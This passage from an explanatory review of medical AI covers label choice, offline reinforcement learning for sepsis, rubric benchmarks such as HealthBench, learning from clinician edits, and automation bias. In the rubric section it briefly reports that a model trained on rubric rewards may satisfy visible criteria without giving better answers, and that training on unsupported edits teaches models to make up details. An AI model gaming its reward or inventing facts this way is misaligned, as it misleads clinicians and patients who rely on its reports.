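If reader B in the example misses 40% of diseased eyes at random, a model trained on B's labels learns to assign a probability of disease of about 60% to eyes that look diseased and 5% to eyes that look healthy. A threshold of 30% would still separate the two groups, so with enough data the model could become more accurate than B. But if B always misses the same 40% because their lesions are small, the model learns to treat eyes with small lesions as healthy, and changing the threshold won't correct this. If B also labeled the test set, these misses would be scored as correct. Consistent errors in a reader's labels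 are therefore a greater concern for developers than random ones.

### Using patients' pain as the label

A 2021 study of knee arthritis by Emma Pierson and colleagues showed why the choice of label matters. Black patients reported more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists gave their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain may have come from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Or the grade, which doctors had developed decades earlier in white British populations, may have missed a source of pain inside the knee.

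The researchers trained a model to predict each patient's own pain score from the knee X-ray alone, then tested it on other patients. The average gap in pain between Black and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' standard grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the model's prediction reduced it to 6.1. According to slides from the National Academies, the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the model's prediction for 43%. The model also predicted pain within racial groups, so it wasn't just detecting a patient's race. Some of the pain that the grade didn't explain therefore had a cause that was visible in the X-ray.

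The model was still a weak predictor of any one person's pain, explaining 16% of the variation compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers couldn't tell which features it used. Models trained without Black patients explained much less of the gap. Few hospitals could repeat the work quickly, because X-rays with pain scores are harder to find than X-rays with radiologists' readings.

### Copying decisions or improving on them

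Treatment records contain clinicians' decisions as well as diagnoses, and *imitation learning* trains a policy to predict those decisions. The policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action *a* for a patient in state *s*. The loss for each recorded decision is −log π(*a*|*s*), which does not depend on what happened to the patient afterwards.

*Offline reinforcement learning* uses the same records to estimate which actions lead to better outcomes. "Offline" means that the program never tries anything on a patient. It estimates a value Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect if a patient in state *s* receives action *a* and the best available treatment after that:

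Q(*s*, *a*) = average of [ reward now + γ · (highest Q in the next state) ]

The discount γ is slightly below 1. Repeating the calculation carries information about survival or death from the end of the stay back to earlier decisions.

A policy that always picked the highest Q would tend to choose treatments that look good only because few patients received them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) sums up the tension: imitation ignores outcomes, while maximizing value drifts toward treatments that the records can't verify. One common compromise is to maximize the average over patients of

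Σ π(*a*|*s*) · Q(*s*, *a*) − β · Σ π(*a*|*s*) · log [ π(*a*|*s*) / *c*(*a*|*s*) ]

where both sums run over the possible actions and *c*(*a*|*s*) is how often clinicians choose action *a* in that state. The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the policy matches clinicians' habits and grows as it departs from them. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses it as one measure of closeness to clinicians, along with how often the two agree. The weight β sets the price of departing. The best policy then makes each action's probability proportional to *c*(*a*|*s*) · exp(Q(*s*, *a*)/β).

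Here is an invented case with three treatments, where Q is the estimated survival in percentage points and the estimate for the rare drug rests on a handful of patients:

| | Standard dose | Higher dose | Rare drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' choices | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Estimated survival | 70% | 75% | 95% |
| Policy with β = 20 | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| Policy with β = 10 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Policy with β = 5 | 29% | 18% | 53% |
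| Policy with no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A very large β reduces the method to imitation learning. Designers can't determine the right value of β from the records, because it depends on how far they trust the 95%.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician (2018), which recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers built it from intensive care records in five steps:

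1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, and sort every block into one of 750 states.
2. Group the doses into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions.
3. Count how often each action took patients from one state to another, ignoring any transition seen fewer than five times.
4. Give a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.
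5. Calculate the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

The cut-off in the third step is a blunt version of the penalty, because it bans the rarest actions and treats the rest alike.

On records from 128 other hospitals, the AI's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The AI had not treated any patients, so the developers used weighted importance sampling, which counts a patient heavily if the doctors did what the AI would have done and hardly at all otherwise. The average record has about 14 blocks. If doctors had an even chance of matching the AI in each, they would match it throughout for only about one patient in 16,000, so a few records can dominate the estimate.

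Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that this method underweights the hard cases. The doctors' score includes patients who died despite good care, but the AI's score barely counts such patients if the AI would have acted differently. They also noticed that a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most runs. Their own version of the AI recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Averaging data over four-hour blocks can also obscure cause and effect. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one block, the average may look normal and the drug may seem unnecessary.

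Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the critics had used a different model, far fewer patients and a single hand-picked example, which are fair objections. They explained that the no-treatment policy scored well because the method can evaluate it only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from the same bias because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. But in explaining the no-treatment result, they conceded that the measure can rank an absurd policy above doctors, so a high score on it is weak evidence for any policy. They agreed that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

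### Newer policies and the missing trials

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained a rule on 3,608 patients and tested it on the records of 10,217 others from 227 hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose care matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in the hospital (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

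That result is fragile. It lost statistical significance when the researchers lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or gave each part of the reward equal weight. They also calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the result entirely if that factor changed both the chance of rule-following care and the risk of death by a little over 45%. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either might be such a factor. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care director Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

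The language-model sepsis policy from 2026 chooses among treatments by weighing their values, as estimated from patient records. It writes its explanation afterwards, so the explanation can't influence the choice. The policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), but this was also calculated from old records in the same database that the AI Clinician's developers used.

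Prospective evidence is thin. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023), the AI Clinician's developers first showed its recommendations to off-duty doctors, then planned to run it live at the bedside in four London intensive care units. Doctors there would record whether each dose seemed appropriate and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. The entry gives no results, and with 64 participants and no control group, the study could not show an effect on survival. A newer entry, from Syfrah (2025), describes a randomized experiment in which participants judge treatment recommendations in written cases, half from an AI and half from the clinician in the case. This design would compare judgment more fairly, but it would not measure outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and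 Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews randomized trials in the field and describes the clinical impact as uncertain, because most research develops models without testing them prospectively.

### What treatment records leave out

Doctors often have reasons for a treatment that they don't record. In the example that Jeter and colleagues chose, doctors tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues thought outside factors probably explained this, but an algorithm is given only the pressure, the dose and the outcome.

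When records leave out what doctors noticed, they can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose doctors give a drug to 100 patients who look gravely ill, but nobody records that judgment. Of these patients, 40 die, whereas 50 would have died without the drug. Of 100 healthier-looking patients who don't get the drug, 10 die. The drug saved ten lives, but in the records it appears to quadruple the death rate. Models can also learn from signs that doctors already suspected a disease, as a sepsis alert did when it used clinicians' own orders.

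Some outcomes are recorded only for patients whom doctors chose to test or treat, a problem known as *selective labels*. The missing biopsies for moles that a dermatologist judged harmless were one example. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients with chest pain for a blocked artery and find one in 40 of them. A model trained only on the tested patients would predict a rate of 20%. A model trained on all 1,000, with the untested patients labeled healthy, would predict 4% and would partly learn which patients doctors tend to test. From these records alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%. Treatment records have the same gap, which is why the no-treatment policy in the sepsis study looked so good.

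Other actions are too rare to evaluate. The AI Clinician's training data had roughly 200,000 four-hour blocks for 18,750 combinations of state and action, or about ten each on average, and doctors' habits spread them very unevenly. If a treatment's true survival rate is 80%, a group of five patients will all survive about a third of the time by chance. A program that searches thousands of combinations for the best one will find many such lucky runs. Komorowski and colleagues try to reassure readers by reporting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237, nearly a third, the AI recommended an action that 5% or fewer had received.

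### Choosing the target

Outcomes are the better target when the hospital records them for everyone, whatever the doctor decided, and when clinicians' judgment is in doubt. The knee study met both conditions, since every participant had an X-ray and a pain score, and the study tested whether the radiologists' grade missed something. It also required only a prediction, whereas learning a treatment policy requires knowing what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, which no record contains.

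Copying clinicians' treatment decisions is usually safer, especially when clinicians broadly agree and an untested departure could be fatal. A model that imitates many doctors may also steer a doctor whose decisions are unusual back toward common practice. But imitation won't lead to a better treatment, and if doctors undertreat some group of patients, the model will too.

Even with perfect records, designers would have to decide which outcome matters. Jeter and colleagues wanted the AI Clinician to be rewarded for maintaining blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments aimed at short-term measures have sometimes worsened long-term survival. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adds that the usual estimates can't directly compare policies trained on different rewards, so the records won't settle the disagreement.

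A policy learned from outcomes is probably most useful for now as a source of treatments to test. The vasopressin rule comes close to starting the drug early in almost every patient, and researchers could compare that approach with usual care in an ordinary randomized trial.

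## Learning from clinicians' ratings and corrections

Chatbots and note-writing software produce free text, and most medical questions have many acceptable answers, so a single correct label rarely exists. Developers instead use clinicians' judgments of finished answers. Clinicians can choose the better of two answers, grade an answer against a list of criteria, or correct a draft during their ordinary work.

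### Choosing between two answers

In preference training, a physician reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a score R. The usual formula, called Bradley-Terry, turns two scores into the probability that a physician prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

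Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for each pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), so training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also mentions direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model.

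When a physician chooses between two answers, the choice doesn't show why they preferred one. The preferred answer may have had the right dose or just a kinder tone. The choice also doesn't show whether either answer was safe.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric makes the reasons explicit. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

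Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grading model checks whether the answer meets it. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), an answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the largest positive total available. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, limited to between 0% and 100%.

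Suppose a user has had a tight chest since morning and asks which antacid to take. The chatbot replies that it can't rule out a heart attack, tells the user to call an ambulance, and recommends aspirin while they wait. An invented rubric might score it like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks about breathlessness, sweating or spreading pain | +6 | No | 0 |
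| Admits that a chat can't rule out a heart attack | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Recommends a drug without asking about allergies or bleeding | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The score is (10 + 4 − 5) / 20 = 45%. If the chatbot had also asked about breathlessness, it would have scored 75% despite giving the same unsafe advice about aspirin. *ClinConsensus* calls this compensatory scoring, because good points offset bad ones and no criterion sets a minimum. The instructions for writing rubrics in *CLR-voyance* (2026) give −5 for mentioning a wrong medication and +7 for mentioning a precaution as examples, so an answer that did both would gain 2 points. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, reduces the problem by deducting 5 points for a safety failure and only 1 for a formatting failure.

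### How far physicians agree with the grader

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree in only about 35% of cases. On HealthBench's own measure, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the grader, GPT-4.1.

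The grader is therefore about as reliable as another physician, which is a modest standard. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, so replacing a few harsh graders would barely reduce disagreement. Missing information seems to matter more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and in about 13% when the conversation was clear, even if the medicine was uncertain.

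### What a rubric rewards about escalation and uncertainty

HealthBench has criteria for emergency referral, asking for missing context and hedging, so a chatbot can earn points by referring a patient to a clinician. The point values determine when a referral improves its expected score. Suppose rubrics give +10 for sending a true emergency to the hospital and −5 for sending someone who didn't need to go. If the chance of an emergency is *p*, recommending the hospital earns 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above one-third. If needless referrals lost no points, the chatbot would maximize its expected score by sending everyone to the hospital.

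Rubric points thus imply a threshold for referral, as the charge *c* for a clinician's time does in learning to defer. But physicians write these criteria one conversation at a time, and probably few of them work out what threshold their points imply.

Rubrics are also a poor test of whether a model expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong. A sentence such as "I can't be sure without an examination" earns points even if the model writes it as often when it is right as when it is wrong.

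Physicians also disagree about when an answer should seek context, refer a patient to emergency care or hedge. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 25.8% of those about emergency referral, the two highest rates among the seven groups of criteria. The rate was lowest for hedging, at 19.2%.

### Errors that nobody listed

In the chest pain example, a tenfold error in the aspirin dose would not change the score, because no criterion mentions the dose. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how common this problem is. They generated answers to benchmark questions, inserted one medical error into a copy of each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

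The original answer and the damaged copy most often tied. On HealthBench, the original won about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, compared with 50% by chance. Rubrics often covered the error of telling a patient who needed urgent care to wait, but they were bad at catching wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which clinicians considered clearly important errors. Checking each claim with a web search caught many of the errors that the rubrics missed, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of the flagged claims were wrong.

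Such gaps matter more when developers use rubrics to train models as well as test them. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses rubric scores as the reward in training and warns that a model may learn to satisfy the visible criteria without giving better answers. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training can make answers more complete but less factual.

### HealthBench's successors and current scores

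According to OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%. By November 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical models, had dropped HealthBench because it no longer distinguished well between models. It instead used HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions.

The new benchmark deducts points for length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. The formula in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) deducts about 7 percentage points more from a 4,400-character answer than from a 2,000-character one. After this adjustment and without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8%.

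*InclusionMed* breaks down the results for newer models by type of task. Among its ten highest-ranked models, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 48.8 for safety and ethics. Safety and ethics scores also varied most, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. However, HealthBench Professional is even worse than the original HealthBench at detecting inserted errors. It performed close to chance in Farrow and colleagues' test, probably in part because it has only about two criteria per question.

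### Why clinicians override recommendations

Collecting corrections takes less extra effort than collecting ratings, because clinicians already make corrections as part of their work. Corrections are also plentiful, and Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. A developer could treat each override as a preference pair in which the clinician's action is preferred to the software's recommendation.

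But an override doesn't always mean that the recommendation was wrong. Singh and colleagues, who work at a company called Altitude, distinguish five reasons for one:

| Reason for the override | Example | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knew something the software didn't | The patient admits to skipping pills | The data the software receives |
| The clinician disagreed on the same facts | High potassium makes the drug a bad choice | The reward model |
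| The clinician had no time | The discussion can wait until next week | Nothing |
| A local rule took priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The software's record of local rules |
| The clinician lacked skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | A separate model of clinicians' skills |

Acceptance is ambiguous too. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may simply be in the habit of clicking "accept".

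Singh and colleagues give an example in which 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start a recommended heart failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. Because only 30% accept the recommendation, the Bradley-Terry formula would score the drug 0.85 below the alternative. The software would then stop recommending a drug that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%.

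As a remedy, Singh and colleagues propose giving less weight to choices by clinicians with less skill in that area. This helps but can't solve the problem alone. Under their formula, clinicians with little skill choose almost at random, so they should still accept a better treatment at least half the time. A 70% override rate would therefore still count against the drug, only less strongly. The software also has to detect that these overrides came from a lack of confidence, and clinicians don't label them that way. Singh and colleagues present no results, so it is unclear how well software could infer the reason.

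They also let the reward depend on how the clinic is paid, because a clinic that earns money from referrals may prefer to refer patients. Such a reward may explain clinicians' behavior, but it seems a poor basis for recommending treatment.

### From one edit to a changed model

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, developed a method for learning from edits to medical notes. Suppose an AI drafts a hospital discharge summary that lists 25 mg of a heart drug. The physician changes this to 50 mg and adds that the patient's daughter will help with the pills. Using their method, a developer could turn these changes into a new model in six steps:

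1. **Capture.** The software saves the notes the model received, its draft and the signed version. It then splits the differences into single-purpose edits, which here means two.
2. **Reason.** A language model classifies each edit as clinical or stylistic, as supported or unsupported by the notes, and as a general improvement or a personal preference. The notes show that the dose went up on day three, so they support the first edit. The daughter's offer came up only at the bedside, so they don't support the second.
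3. **Review.** Clinicians check a sample of these classifications.
4. **Retraining.** The developer removes the sentence about the daughter, keeps the new dose, and trains the model to produce the resulting summary.
5. **Testing.** The developer compares the old and new models on other patients, looking for both omissions and invented facts.
6. **Release.** Hospitals receive the new version, after any regulatory step it requires.

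The sentence about the daughter is true, but the information wasn't in the model's input. Training on many such additions teaches a model to make up plausible details. Jeong and colleagues estimate that in 30,000 real visits documented with an AI product, more than 45% of the edited notes had at least one unsupported edit.

Real edits are not publicly available, so the training experiment used simulated ones. Three small open models drafted summaries for 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Jeong and colleagues then trained the three models on either all the edits or a filtered set.

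Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less accurate. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, a score for matching medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while an accuracy rating on a five-point scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Removing the unsupported edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten patients found the same pattern. For eight of the ten patients, they rated the original model's summary as better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits matched or beat the original for nine.

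This is good evidence that unfiltered edits can do harm, but weaker evidence of how well filtering would work in a hospital. A simulated editor doesn't get tired or leave a mistake uncorrected because the next patient is waiting. The classifier also agreed with clinicians on only about 78% of edits when judging whether the notes supported them, and on 52% when separating general improvements from personal preferences. Also removing the edits it labelled as personal preferences gave mixed results, perhaps because some were useful corrections.

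### When the model's influence confirms the model

A model can also affect the records that developers later use to judge it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the model flags 70 of them. Clinicians working without the model would catch 20 of the 30 it misses, but when they can see its output, they sometimes accept a wrong "healthy" result. For simplicity, assume they always confirm the 70 correct flags.

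| How often clinicians follow a wrong "healthy" result they would have caught | Sick patients found | Model's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 70/90 = 78% |
| Half the time | 80 | 70/80 = 88% |
| 90% of the time | 72 | 70/72 = 97% |

The model's true sensitivity is 70% throughout. As clinicians trust it more, they find fewer sick patients, yet the model appears to improve because the records show fewer of its misses. In the last row, the records list 28 sick patients as healthy. A developer who retrains on these records will teach the next version to miss similar patients.

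As one remedy, the hospital can hide the model's output for a random sample of patients, and developers can use only these unaided reads to measure its accuracy. In the example, this would keep apparent sensitivity at 78% however much clinicians trusted the model for other patients. An easier option is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the model's, though they may put in less effort if they know the model's answer will follow.

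Unaided reads still miss the 10 patients whom neither the clinicians nor the model would catch. Finding them requires checking outcomes, such as later diagnoses or the results of further tests on a random sample of patients whom everyone considered healthy. Outcomes can also mislead, because clinicians act on predictions. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents a collapse, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record. Developers therefore need to store what the model showed, when the clinician saw it and what treatment followed.

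### Changing a device after approval

Regulators have a reason to lock medical software after reviewing it, because a version trained on new corrections may be worse. But requiring a full application for every update would make regular learning impractical. The US compromise is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes before making them and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan along with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance on these plans.

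According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the maker can then release the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one. Some other changes still need a new application.

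For example, the maker of a chest X-ray model might plan to retrain it twice a year on new films from adults and release each version only if its sensitivity on a set of test films is at least 90%. Extending the model to children would fall outside that plan.

Few companies use these plans so far. In a research letter described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of devices from 2023 to 2025 had no plan.

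A plan also depends on how the maker builds its test set. The model in the table above has a true sensitivity of 70%, so it would fail a 90% requirement if tested on films with reliable outcomes. It would score 97% and pass if the maker took the test set's answers from clinicians who had usually followed the model.

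## When clinicians and patients trust the system too much or too little

Developers estimate *q*, the clinician's chance of being right about a patient, from past readings. Once the system is in use, that chance can change depending on what the AI shows clinicians, when it shows it, and how few cases it leaves them to decide.

A small drop in clinicians' accuracy can make the rule wrong. Patient B in the earlier example went to the clinician because *q*, minus the 0.05 charge for the clinician's time, was 0.92, just above the model's 0.90. If clinicians are right only 93% of the time when the software hands them such a case, the 0.92 falls to 0.88, and the AI should have kept the patient.

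Trust, meaning a willingness to rely on the AI, is warranted only for the kinds of cases on which the AI is reliable enough. Asking clinicians to trust it either more or less in general therefore doesn't solve the problem. A radiologist who accepts 90% of an AI's findings may be accepting too many or too few, depending on which 10% they reject.

### Telling clinicians that the AI deferred

A system that defers can disclose the deferral, show its uncertain answer, do both, or do neither. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment on wildlife data by Bondi and colleagues, in which people were more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but couldn't see its prediction. In contrast, clinicians in the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues did worse when they learned that a model had abstained.

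One possible explanation is that people can take the same message to mean "this one is hard" and look more closely, or to mean "the AI found nothing" and feel reassured. That is a guess, and the two experiments differed in many other ways. A hospital should therefore test the message on its own clinicians before relying on any estimate of *q*.

### Physicians who followed planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial that tested whether 44 physicians in Pakistan would follow incorrect advice from a language model. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the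 researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who got bad advice were right on only about 62% of the cases where they got it. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

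The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Half of the recommendations were wrong, which is probably far more than a physician would see in practice, so the overall loss would be smaller in a clinic. But rarer errors might also be harder to notice. Every participant had taken the training course, so the trial also can't show whether training affects the bias, although Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that it made no difference. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough protection.

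### Whether physicians can still catch AI errors

Ashoo, a physician who writes about medical AI, describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They caught 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The encounters were simulated, and experienced physicians might do better.

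This matters for any design that relies on sign-off. If Utah's AI prescriber made one serious error in 500 renewals and reviewers noticed only 15.8% of such errors, the chance that 250 reviews would turn up no error would be 92%, compared with 61% if reviewers noticed every error. Checking a renewal is a different task from checking a page of medical text, so reviewers could catch a much larger share.

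Ashoo suggests why checking is so hard. A physician can look up a citation fairly quickly, but judging whether the model read the study correctly takes longer, and judging whether several correctly quoted studies support the conclusion for this patient takes longer still. Doing all of that would repeat most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

### Radiologists who weighed the advice badly

Clinicians also underuse good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model alone did better than the physicians.

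The most detailed evidence on why comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes how the 227 radiologists in the Collab-CXR dataset used an AI's predictions for two broad findings. The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the radiologists' and the AI's predictions would have reached 0.88. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their average performance, while giving them the patient's history did.

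The AI's predictions moved the participants' answers 18.3% closer to its own. Only 13% of participants thought the tool unlikely to help in practice, so general distrust doesn't explain the result.

Agarwal and colleagues instead identify two errors in how the radiologists combined the evidence. The first, automation neglect, is giving the AI's prediction too little weight compared with one's own view. The second is treating the AI's evidence as independent, when both the AI and the radiologist are looking at the same film. Their model of the radiologist's final view is, in simplified form,

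final odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

where odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The strength is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the patient has the disease than if not. A *b* below 1 means automation neglect.

Suppose one patient in five has a disease, so the starting odds are 0.25. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 70%, or odds of 2.33. The AI's output is 60%, or odds of 1.5, which is six times the starting odds. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should multiply 2.33 by 6 and conclude 93%. If the AI's output is based on the same shadow and adds nothing new, she should stay at 70%. But if she treats its evidence as independent and gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies by the square root of 6, about 2.4, and concludes 85%.

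She has made both errors and ends up too confident. Persuading her to give the AI full weight would make her answer worse, because she would then conclude 93%. On a different film, where the AI had detected something she missed, giving its output half weight would leave her too cautious.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much each prediction really added to what the radiologist already knew, and compared the radiologist's error with and without AI. Error here is the gap between the stated probability and the expert panel's answer, from 0 to 1:

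| What the AI's prediction added | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least as much as it seemed to | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Less than it seemed to | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Evidence for the opposite conclusion | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains in the first row and the losses in the other two almost cancel. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent and worsened their performance when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and worsened the performance of those who were already confident that the finding was absent.

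This favors ordinary deferral. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given how the radiologists actually behaved. When missing a disease is very harmful, the best policy for airspace opacity involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist works without seeing the AI's prediction. Giving a radiologist the prediction was rarely the best option, although Sun and colleagues' large gain on the same X-rays came from doing so. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI, so better training might change the best policy.

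The participants had seen only fifty example patients with the AI's output before they started, and the AI dates from 2019. With months of feedback on a newer system, they could learn when to rely on it. Some may also need this feedback less than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked at 15 findings in the same data and found that accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. These associations were modest and not statistically significant in every part of the data.

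### Five years of use in one hospital system

Outside experiments, radiologists' reliance on AI can change a lot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, before and after a US hospital system introduced an AI tool. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert.

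Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. Death rates stayed about the same, but they are not a sensitive measure of a change in one kind of reading.

How often a radiologist agrees with the AI is a poor measure of how carefully they check it. One study recorded how often radiologists hovered over an alert to look at it. Those who hovered over 8% of alerts and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81% of positive findings, while the group in between agreed with 91%. The group that hovered least seems to have bypassed the tool, and the group that hovered most seems to have examined its findings closely. A manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell these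 two groups apart.

Follow-up scans don't settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient had another scan within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan.

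### Detection rates after routine AI use in colonoscopy

Clinicians who rely on an AI for long enough may become worse without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centers that had started using AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

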